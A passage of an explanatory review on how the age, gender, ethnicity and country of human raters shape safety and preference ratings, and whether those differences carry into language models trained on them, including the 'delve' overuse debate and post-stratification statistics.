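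Some of the regional differences may also come from language. Participants could say that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. People in China seem unlikely to have understood American internet comments better than Americans did, but they may have been more reluctant to admit confusion. If so, some of their ratings were guesses, which could be mistaken for cultural differences in the data.

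### Unsafe chatbots and harmful images

Safety ratings are closer to the work that AI developers pay for. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected them for conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the more carefully balanced part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers discarded the work of 19 as unreliable, leaving 104. Each person answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as rating it unsafe. In the other part, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

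*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the first part. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot responded cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 16 (70%) called this unsafe, compared with nine (36%) of the 25 White raters. The history of racist killings in the United States may explain the difference. But with groups this small, chance would produce a gap that large in a few per cent of conversations, so a researcher with 350 conversations could expect to find several.

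To look for patterns across the whole dataset, Homan and colleagues combined both parts, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, in a multilevel model. In simplified form it is

rating = baseline + demographics + rater + conversation + error

The "rater" term accounts for how strict each person is, so a strict person's ratings no longer count as independent evidence about everyone of the same age or ethnicity. This avoids the main problem with the POPQUORN analysis.

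Age had a clear effect, with the odds of a more severe rating falling by about a third from each generation to the next older one. (One passage in the paper has the direction reversed, but the coefficients and the discussion both indicate that younger raters were stricter.) Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

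The result for South Asian women is hard to interpret because the model has no term for country. Many of the South Asian raters presumably lived in India, so the difference could come from living there or from how a contractor in India recruited and trained its staff.

Demographics explained little of why some raters were stricter than others. In a model without demographic information, the typical spread between raters was a factor of 2.33 on the paper's odds scale. After Homan and colleagues added age, gender, ethnicity, education and several of their combinations, it was still 2.25. The model's general predictors account for nearly 30% of the variation in ratings, but that share is not due to demographics alone, because the predictors include the phase of the project in which people gave their ratings, and the later conversations were more harmful by design. Adding all the general predictors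 raised the total variation explained only from 58.8% to 60.4%.

When Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their index to the 350 conversations, they found no effect of age or gender alone. Among the combinations of ethnicity and gender, only the index for White men (1.26) remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The nine White men agreed with one another largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

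These results do not necessarily contradict the age effect that Homan and colleagues found. Their model included Indian raters and measured how strict each group was, whereas the index measures whether members of a group flag the same conversations. Young people could flag more conversations than older people without agreeing on which ones.

The clearest divide in DICES was between raters and safety specialists. Aroyo and colleagues had in-house specialists label the 350 conversations, and the specialists disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the specialist judged the conversation unsafe and the majority did not. A company that switched from crowdworkers to specialists could therefore change its safety labels substantially without changing its raters' ages or ethnicities.

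Ratings of images show similar patterns. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE to study overlapping groups. They recruited 23 to 25 people through Prolific for each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and 637 people remained after quality checks. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, together with the prompts that had produced them. The researchers distributed the images so that nearly every group saw nearly all of them.

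Rastogi and colleagues estimate a probability of 0.57 that a Black rater will find an image more harmful than a White rater will, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability is 0.55 for a woman compared with a man, and 0.503 for someone from Generation Z compared with someone from Generation X. The generational difference is statistically significant because almost any difference is detectable with about 32,000 ratings, but it is far too small to matter. Overall agreement between raters was low, at 0.24.

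The gaps also depended on the wording of the question. The figures above come from asking people how harmful they personally found an image. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful others would find it, the gaps shrank by more than half, with the probabilities falling to 0.53 for Black versus White raters and 0.52 for women versus men.

In DIVE, the group association index also differed by generation among Black raters. It was 1.39 for Generation Z and 1.30 for millennials, but only 1.06 for Generation X. Separate totals for age and ethnicity would not show this difference.

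These gaps are probably larger than they would be for ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues selected images that people had already submitted as unsafe and prioritized those on which trained raters had been most evenly split.

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found much less difference between groups. To compare the advice language models give with the advice people would prefer, they used Google's Gemini 3 to write short dilemmas with two possible actions, such as whether a manager who is afraid of layoffs should admit it to an equally frightened team. Three people checked each dilemma, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three approved. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the better action.

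In every dilemma, one action showed more of a particular trait: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness. Women chose the more empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. Participants from England and the United States both chose it 42% of the time. All four groups chose the more assertive action 49% of the time.

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the choices as consistent across groups, and they mostly were. The biggest gap between sizeable groups was in empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for people aged 45 to 54. With about 3,000 ratings from those two groups, chance may not fully explain the gap. But each person supplied roughly 40 ratings, so the evidence is weaker than that total suggests.

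Averages over hundreds of dilemmas can also hide disagreement. Suppose one group favours the empathetic action towards a grieving colleague but not towards a brother who owes money, and another group has the opposite view. Both groups would choose empathy half the time, despite disagreeing on both cases. Comparing groups on each dilemma would reveal this, but ten ratings per dilemma are too few to divide by age or gender.

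People from the United States or England, which share a language and much of their culture, gave about 93% of the ratings. The study is decent evidence that age and gender have little effect on average preferences about such advice in those countries, but it offers almost no evidence about whether people in Lagos would prefer the same advice.

### Which tasks divide people

The table shows the gaps between groups alongside the agreement between individuals. The agreement figures are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different scales and most used material that people were likely to disagree about.

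| Task and study | Raters | Group differences | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive Reddit comments (*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*) | 262 in the US | Black raters 0.29 points above White raters on a 5-point scale; no clear gap between men and women | 0.29 |
| Politeness of emails (same study) | 506 in the US | Black raters 0.13 points above White raters; women 0.04 below men | 0.43 |
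| Offensive comments across 21 countries (Davani and colleagues) | 4,309 | North Americans' agreement 0.143 with one another, 0.110 with others | About 0.11 |
| Chatbot safety (Aroyo and colleagues, 350 conversations) | 104 in the US | No clear association for age or gender alone; some for ethnicity and gender combined | About 0.17 |
| Harmful images (Rastogi and colleagues) | 637 | Black rater stricter than White rater with probability 0.57; woman stricter than man, 0.55 | 0.24 |
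| Everyday advice (Taubenfeld and colleagues) | 550, mostly US and England | Up to 6 percentage points by age; 2 or less between men and women | Not given as one figure |

Gender alone seems to predict ratings poorly. The gender gaps in the table are small or absent, and Prabhakaran and colleagues describe an earlier study of sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) that found systematic disagreement between racial groups but not between men and women.

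Evidence about politics is limited. DICES included a question about political content, and 14% of its 350 conversations were on political topics. But Homan, Prabhakaran and their colleagues combined the answers to all the safety questions into one verdict, so their results cannot show whether groups disagree more about political content than about insults or dangerous advice.

Groups can also differ on tasks that have right answers. In POPQUORN's reading test, 459 people marked the part of a passage that answered a question. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored about 0.06 higher than people with only a high school education. White raters scored about 0.03 higher than Black raters, a gap that the paper connects to unequal education in the United States. Because these differences are in accuracy rather than point of view, a developer can deal with them by giving every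 applicant a reading test. The results would be more informative than the applicants' ethnicity.

Small gaps between groups matter most when a developer compares two models of similar quality. Suppose one group prefers model A to model B 54% of the time and another group does so 45% of the time. Model A would win with 51.3% of the votes if 70% of the raters came from the first group, but lose with 47.7% if only 30% did. If the groups instead preferred A 80% and 71% of the time, A would win with any mix of raters, even though the gap is the same. Researchers can use PRISM's data to check how often real rankings depend on the mix.

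### Values, experience and self-description

Age and ethnicity are partly stand-ins for people's beliefs and experiences, so measuring these directly might work better. Davani and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire of 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". The answers measure how much someone cares about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity.

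Davani and colleagues then grouped participants with similar values into six clusters and compared the clusters with the eight regions. Each region had more people in some clusters than in others, so values and region are related but not the same. The researchers conclude that individual moral values shape regional differences in what people find offensive.

That is a good reason to think that values add something to country of residence, but not yet a reason to replace one with the other. The direct test would be to predict new participants' ratings from their values alone and from their region alone, and see which predictions were closer. Another complication is that participants filled in the questionnaire after rating 40 comments, many of them unpleasant, which may have affected their answers about care or respect.

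Ratings can also vary with experiences that people in different demographic groups share. Homan and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kumar and colleagues in which more than 17,000 people rated social media posts. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call a post toxic, but people who often saw others being targeted online were less likely to, possibly because they had become used to seeing abuse.

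Another approach is to ask people which parts of their background mattered for a particular judgment. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, call this reflexive annotating. They asked 30 workers on Prolific to rate the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare. The workers then highlighted passages they thought fair or unfair, tagged them with aspects of their own identity, such as gender or class, and explained the connection. Five of them also gave interviews.

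People thought different aspects of identity were relevant to different texts. The same person might mention gender when reading the job advertisement and ethnicity or class when reading about skincare. People also reacted differently to the same words. One Black woman felt good about the promise of "flawless fairness" because she was unhappy with her skin, while a White woman took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Another participant first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual speakers.

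A fixed list of demographic attributes would miss most of this. But Arzberger and colleagues did not test whether the explanations predict ratings better than demographics do, and 30 people rating two texts would be too few to do so. The exercise also began with questions about ethnicity, gender and disability, which probably encouraged participants to explain their judgments in those terms. The tags were sometimes unreliable. For example, one participant wrote about people on low incomes but tagged the passage "gender".

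Reflexive annotating is also slow. Participants took an average of 32 minutes to annotate two texts, including the introductory exercises, while the median POPQUORN rater scored 50 comments in 13 minutes. Some reflexive annotators found it upsetting to revisit experiences of discrimination, and others wrote as little as possible. The method would make more sense for a few difficult cases, perhaps while a developer is still writing its guidelines, than for thousands of routine comparisons.

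### Volunteers, filters and chance

Everyone in these studies had signed up for paid rating work or online surveys, so they may not be typical of the groups they belong to. D3CODE also required participants to report a high level of English. An Egyptian who reads English fluently and joins survey panels may have more in common with an American panel member than with most Egyptians, in which case the study understates the differences between countries. It could also overstate them if the panel recruits students in one country and office workers in another, because the results would then show a difference that has little to do with culture.

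This problem is more serious when the raters are supposed to represent the public than when the aim is to predict how a developer's raters will behave, because developers often hire from the same kinds of platform.

Quality checks can change the results too. The DICES pool for the 350 conversations started with 62 women and 61 men. After the checks, the researchers removed five women and 14 men, leaving 57 women and 47 men. One ground for removal was giving every conversation the same label. Someone who does that may be careless, but may also sincerely believe that nothing a chatbot writes is dangerous. If more men than women believe this, the check would hide part of a real difference.

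Researchers who compare enough groups will find some differences by chance. Rastogi and colleagues calculated the group association index for 41 groups and combinations of groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would be statistically significant by chance. Twelve were, so chance cannot explain them all, but only three remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons: Black raters as a whole, Black millennials and Black raters in Generation Z.

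Differences between groups are harder to estimate when the groups are very small. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters without a college education were about three times as likely as comparable White raters to call a conversation unsafe. But the study had only ten Indigenous raters, and the estimate is based on only some of them. The plausible range runs from 0.79 to 15.71 times as likely, so these raters may even have been less likely to call a conversation unsafe. Prabhakaran and colleagues limited how many overlapping groups they examined to reduce the risk of findings like this.

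The best check on a result is whether it appears again with other raters and other material. Black raters rated comments in POPQUORN as more offensive, and images in DIVE as more harmful, than White raters did, though race alone had no clear effect in DICES. The effect of age is less consistent. People over 60 were stricter than young adults about Reddit comments, but younger people were stricter about chatbot conversations, and age made almost no difference for images.

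## Training studies: does the evaluator pool predict how the model behaves?

Differences between groups of raters affect users only if they carry over into the model that learns from the ratings. The most direct test is to train copies of the same model on different groups' ratings and compare the results. When researchers did this, the choice of group changed the models slightly, and several technical choices changed them more.

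### Training on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The answers came from a chatbot without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each of the 1,761 answers received about three ratings per scale, and the raters disagreed in roughly 85% of cases.

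Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The paper describes this as men rating the answers "18% less toxic", which makes the gap sound larger than it is. If half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of the men would. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' were 44% higher than White participants'. Americans and Germans did not clearly differ on any of the five scales.

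Ali and colleagues then trained copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

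where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same curve as in the InstructGPT formula, and s(answer) is the logarithm of the new model's probability of producing that answer divided by the original model's probability. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than before to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the rejected one.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Chance is unlikely to explain any of these differences. In each case, the group that had rated the original answers more generously produced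 the model with the worse score. A plausible explanation is that when raters accept mildly insensitive answers, training on their ratings does less to discourage similar ones.

These comparisons used extreme pools, such as all women against all men, but real pools are usually mixed. If the effect grew in proportion to the share of women, raising that share from 50% to 60% would lower the toxicity score by only 0.0035. The models were also small, and their makers had mostly removed any safety training, which left plenty of room for improvement. A company's finished chatbot might change less.

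A more serious limitation is that the final scores depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, but no new Black or conservative participants rated the finished models. Such participants might have found the models trained on their own group's ratings perfectly sensitive. The experiment therefore supports the second link, that judgments carry into the model, but does not show which model would serve each group better.

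### Rating scales and disagreement

The same study lets readers compare the effect of raters' gender with the effects of design choices that demographic tables rarely include. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced the models' toxicity scores by 0.242. Ali and colleagues then varied the rating scale, the way they combined ratings, and the training method. The alternative training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model produces several answers to a prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average.

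| Options compared | Difference in toxicity score | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | Real pools are rarely all one gender |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | The two-point version drops neutral ratings |
| Average rating or majority vote | 0.071 | Majority vote often has to break ties |
| Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 | Keeping every rating gives more training examples |
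| Direct preference optimisation or GRPO | 0.139 | The methods use ratings in different forms |
| Every rating or only unanimous ones | 0.203 | Requiring unanimity discards most answers |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that discarding it makes models less safe. That may be right, but the largest differences could partly come from the amount of training data. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer, and requiring unanimity excludes most answers.

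Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer, because both leave one rating per answer. Averaging still did better, by twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. But three raters choosing from five options will often all disagree, and the researchers broke those ties at random. This probably explains why majority vote reduced toxicity by 0.158, hardly more than the 0.146 from keeping one rater's rating. With ten raters per answer, majority vote might do much better.

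Training could also change qualities that the raters weren't judging. Models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 0.068 in emotional awareness, nearly as much as the 0.083 gained by models trained on emotional awareness ratings. Readers therefore need to know what the raters judged as well as who they were, and even then training may affect more qualities than expected.

### Dialects, languages and opinions about countries

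Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine released models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. Such models learn first from internet text, then from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally from preferences between answers (preference tuning). Because the researchers used other people's models, they could not change one part of the training at a time. Three of the four finished chatbots had learned from GPT-4's preferences instead of people's, so the study is only indirect evidence about pools of human evaluators.

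Ryan and colleagues tested dialects using transcripts of a guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. One player gave clues to a secret word, and the model had to guess the word from the transcript. The base models were right about 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. After further training, the models improved on all three dialects, but the gap between dialects grew from about one percentage point to as much as 17.1 points.

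Most of that gap appeared before preference tuning. In one Mistral model, training on example answers raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference tuning then changed little, though one model improved significantly only on American English. A table describing the people who compared answers would therefore have been little help in predicting the gap. The base models scored too low to show much of a gap, so they may already have known American English better, but the difference became visible only after they had learned to play the game.

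The results for languages were more encouraging. Although the developers intended the chatbots mainly for English, reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the example answers. About 13% of the examples for Tülu, one of the Llama-based models, were in other languages, apparently by accident. Tülu improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages but got worse at a second task, finding answers in Bengali passages. Only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali.

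The models also moved closer to American opinions. Ryan and colleagues gave them 245 survey questions and measured how closely their answers matched those of people in seven countries. Llama 2 initially matched Nigerians better than Americans by 2.5 percentage points, but its chat version matched Americans better by 3.5. The other models shifted in the same direction, and also moved towards American opinions relative to Chinese and Jordanian ones. There was little change relative to German, Australian or Brazilian opinions.

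Starling, one of the Mistral-based chatbots, is the clearest warning about predicting behaviour from preferences. Ryan and colleagues used its reward model to score answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. The model's overall ranking of countries closely matched Americans' views in a 2017 Gallup poll (rank correlation 0.926). From that ranking alone, someone might have guessed that Americans had supplied the preferences, but they came from GPT-4.

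Those preferences also had little effect on the chatbot. Starling's ranking of countries barely resembled its reward model's and stayed close to the original Mistral model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning seldom included questions about countries, so the reward model had little effect on those answers. If they are right, even someone who knew exactly what the evaluators thought of each country could not have used that to predict the chatbot's opinions.

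### Predicting one person's judgment

Other studies use people's demographics to predict their individual ratings. The predictions are mostly poor, even on tasks where groups differ on average. Part of the reason is the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each member.

Suppose 70% of group A and 60% of group B call a comment offensive. Group A is stricter on average. But if we pick one person at random from each group, the person from A will be stricter only 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4). The person from B will be stricter 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6), and the two will agree 54% of the time.

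Knowing someone's group doesn't help to predict their answer in this example either, because the best guess for both groups is "offensive". If the groups are the same size, that guess will be right 65% of the time. The group figures are still useful for predicting averages. In a pool with 80% of its members from A, 68% would flag the comment, compared with 62% in a pool with 20% from A.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics improve predictions of individual ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity judgments by 5,002 people in the United States, from data that Kumar and colleagues collected in 2021. Their basic model had one part that processed the comment and a small separate part for each annotator, trained to capture that person's rating habits. They then added a part shared by everyone of the same gender, and did the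 same for age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random.

The shared parts made no significant difference for any group. For women, the predictions' macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic comments, was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. But in each test the model had already learned from an average of roughly 17 ratings per annotator, so knowing an annotator's group could add little. A harder and more useful test is to predict the judgments of someone whose ratings the model has never seen.

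Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran that test with a larger language model, Llama 3 8B. They combined five sets of ratings by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some of the ratings came from POPQUORN and DICES, where other researchers had found some differences between groups. They compared four kinds of input to the model: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with a number identifying the annotator; and the text with both.

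When the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, profiles improved its predictions, but identifying numbers improved them much more. Adding a profile to the identifying number did not help further. For people whose ratings the model had not seen, profiles made almost no difference.

Profiles had seemed useful at first because of annotators with a unique combination of attributes, who accounted for nearly all the improvement. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. Profiles that many annotators shared produced no consistent improvement.

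Demographics may still have an effect, because a model may need thousands of annotators to learn a small one, and the safety data had only 104. All the annotators were in the United States, so country could not improve predictions. *Beyond Demographics* describes other work with different results. In a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, demographic information improved predictions, while annotators' ID numbers made them worse. In work on sexist language by Jiang and colleagues, attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics.

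Researchers can also skip training and instead give a language model someone's demographic profile and ask it to answer as that person would. Orlikowski and colleagues tried this in the 2025 study with versions of Llama 3 that they had not trained on the ratings. Adding profiles sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the predictions were generally poor. Beck and colleagues had earlier found similar results, though some researchers have reported success in simulating survey answers this way.

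Simulated people may also agree with each other too much. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that chat models given a demographic profile put most of their probability on a single answer, which hides the disagreement within the group. A developer with no Hausa-speaking raters would therefore take a considerable risk by asking a model to simulate one.

Newer work has tried to match the spread of opinion in a whole population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains models on the distribution of people's answers to each question. It contrasts this with a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues that simulates communities with separate models, then weights each model by its community's share of the population. That method assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Correct population shares would not help much if the simulated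 Democrats and Republicans gave answers that real ones would reject.

### "Delve"

The best-known attempt to connect a chatbot's behaviour with the people who trained it concerns ChatGPT's overuse of "delve". In April 2024 the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern proposed an explanation in a column republished as AOL's *TechScape*. According to the passage quoted in Elezea's *How cheap outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (2024), AI companies hire English-speaking workers in low-wage countries, and "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. The workers' language could have passed into the model.

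This might have happened in two ways. In the quoted passage, workers provide examples, which the model would imitate directly. In Willison's (2024) summary of the theory, annotators compare answers, so they would only have had to prefer answers containing "delve". Finding that Nigerian annotators like the word would support the second explanation but would not test the first.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first measured the change in word use across 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. "Delve" and its variants rose from about one use per million words in 2020 to 28 in 2024. They identified 21 word forms, including "intricate" and "underscores", that had become more common without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more often than human authors did.

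They then looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no evidence that the words were more common in any national variety. This is only weak evidence against the Nigerian explanation, because most of the national samples have only about a million words. If "delve" was as rare in them as it was in PubMed abstracts in 2020, each would contain about one example, so even a fairly large difference between countries could go unnoticed.

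Juzek and Ward also compared two versions of Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as human ones to the base version, but considerably more predictable to the chat version. This suggests that something in the chat version's extra training encourages the style. It could be human preferences, example answers or both.

In an online experiment, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words. They showed no clear overall preference but tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. By then, some participants may have recognised "delve" as a sign of AI writing. The participants were also Indian, so the result is weak evidence about Nigerian annotators.

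A second study recruited participants more like the workforce in Hern's theory. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 to continue 9,853 abstracts, then identified the words that the chat version used more, such as "nuanced", which it used about 84 times as often. They showed pairs of abstracts, one with many of these words and one with few, to 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

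Juzek and Ward regard this preference as real but slight. A simple test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent supports them. But they also fitted a model that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person, and it gives the 52.4% figure a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an even split remains plausible. They report this model's result as highly significant, but the test compares the share with zero instead of 50%. They also excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

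Even a firm preference would not show that African annotators caused the overuse of "delve". Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing "delve" and the other best-known AI words, because participants might have recognised them. They also had no comparison group in Britain or the United States. If people there preferred the same abstracts just as often, the annotators' location would not explain the overuse.

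Juzek and Ward also suggest that the models may have picked up younger people's language, since annotators tend to be young and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Annotators in a hurry might also treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they live. The researchers leave open whether age, location, dialect or the task itself is responsible.

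Researchers could test the theory properly by showing the same answers to Nigerian and British annotators of similar ages, working at the same speed for the same pay. If the Nigerian annotators preferred "delve" more often, researchers could then train a separate model on each group's choices and count how often each model used the word. To apply the result to ChatGPT, they would also need to know who had written and compared answers for OpenAI, and how many of those answers each group had contributed.

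### What else shapes the model

A pool's preferences have to pass through many other stages before they affect an answer that a user reads. The main influences, roughly in the order they enter, are:

- Pretraining data. The base model already has habits and opinions from internet text, and Starling's ranking of countries stayed close to Mistral's despite its reward model.
- Example answers. These had more effect than preference tuning on the dialect gap, and the people who wrote them may not be the people who compared answers later.
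- The choice of prompts. Annotators' views about countries or religion can have little influence if nobody asks them to judge answers on those subjects.
- The answers on offer. Annotators can only choose from what the model produces. Ali and colleagues cite a finding from Zhang, Milli and colleagues' work on Community Alignment that the answers of 21 models varied less than the preferences of people in five countries. A group whose preferred answer never appears cannot select it.
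- Instructions. OpenAI's request for epistemic humility may have produced hedging in InstructGPT whatever its contractors' backgrounds were.
- Filtering. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, and removals can fall more heavily on one group, as they did on men in DICES.
- Aggregation. Majority voting can remove a minority's judgments completely, even though its members still appear in the headcount.
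- The training method. Direct preference optimisation and GRPO produced quite different models from the same people's ratings.
- Written principles. Under Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model learns partly from a fixed set of principles, so whoever writes them may have more influence than a large number of annotators.
- Later training. Llama's chat versions also learn to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse dangerous requests. Each addition could weaken or strengthen an earlier preference, particularly when it covers the same kind of request.

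A developer could measure the combined effect of these stages by removing one group's judgments, repeating the later training and comparing the two models' answers. It would then have to ask other members of that group to rate both models to find out whether the change matters to them. Repeating all the later training would be expensive for a large model, but a developer could start by retraining only the reward model and checking which answers it ranks differently.

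## The statistics of predicting deployment performance from a pool's composition

Suppose a developer asks a pool of raters to test a finished chatbot, and a bank wants to use their ratings to predict what share of its customers would approve of the answers. If the raters differ from the customers in age or language, their average approval could predict the customers' approval poorly. Pollsters correct for such differences with post-stratification, which weights each group's average in the sample by that group's share of the target population. The calculation is simple, but it requires conditions that rater pools often don't meet and figures that developers rarely publish.

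This kind of prediction also applies only to people who rate the finished system. Predicting from the people whose ratings were used to train the system would be harder, because many other stages come between their preferences and the finished system.

### Reweighting the groups

If every user belongs to exactly one group, then

approval among users = sum over groups of (group's share of users × approval among that group's users)

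The bank can find the shares in its customer records, but it doesn't yet know how each group of customers will react. Post-stratification uses the raters' answers instead:

predicted approval = sum over groups of (group's share of users × group's average in the pool)

Suppose 70% of the pool comes from group A, whose raters approve of 90% of the answers, and 30% comes from group B, whose raters approve of 60%. The pool's average approval is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. If 20% of users belong to A and 80% to B, the predicted approval among users is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. Reweighting by the user mix matters only if the groups disagree, as they did modestly about offensive comments in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*.

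The prediction will be right if three things are true:

- The pool includes every group of users. If the bank has Hausa-speaking customers and the pool has no Hausa speakers, there is no average to reweight.
- Raters in each group would answer the question in the same way, on average, as users in that group.
- The raters judged answers like the ones that users will receive. People's approval of holiday recommendations is weak evidence about advice on a failed bank transfer.

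Now suppose that group B's raters were all fluent English speakers who were used to online work, and that only 40% of group B's users approve. The true approval rate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. Post-stratification helps by cutting the error from 31 points to 16, but the bank would still greatly overestimate approval. Nobody could detect this error from the developer's demographic table, because the table would be the same if the prediction were perfect.

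Statisticians often write the correction as a weight for each rater, equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Here each rater from A would count as 0.29 of a person and each rater from B as 2.67. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested such weights on training data in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They simulated a population in which half the people were more inclined than the other half to call a tweet offensive. They trained one classifier on a pool with twice as many people from the less inclined group, and another on the same pool with every label from the smaller group copied once.

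The copying largely fixed the classifier's estimated probabilities, bringing them about as close to the population's views as those of a classifier trained on a balanced pool. The imbalance had hardly affected its yes-or-no predictions, so a developer who checked only those could have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rarer, the weights brought no clear improvement except on tweets that people disagreed about. The simulation is also an easy test, because the simulated people differed only by group, so raters in group B resembled everyone else in group B by design.

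### Shares without averages

Even the first correction, from 0.81 to 0.66, requires each group's average approval rate, which a table of the pool's composition doesn't include. Suppose the developer publishes only the overall approval rate of 0.81 and the 70% and 30% shares. Group B's average could be anywhere from 0.37, if everyone in A approved, to 1. The prediction for users could then be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.95.

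OpenAI published a table of its evaluators' demographics in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). The evaluators were 48% female and 50% male, 74% were white, and 8% were aged 45 to 54, the oldest group listed. The paper's graphs break the ratings down by topic, such as health or terrorism, but a reader would need ratings broken down by age to predict how the model would do among older users. The sociodemographic figures that Díaz and colleagues request in CrowdWorkSheets have the same limitation.

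### A reweighted ranking of chatbots

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, show what a developer could do with fuller data. They work for Prolific, which recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 chatbots. Each participant chose a topic, discussed it with two chatbots at once and picked the better one. The researchers estimated a general skill for each chatbot and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. They then averaged the adjustments using census shares:

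skill in the population = general skill + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment) / √3

The division keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one alone.

Chatbot rankings varied most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Some of these shifts in rank may reflect tiny differences in skill, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable.

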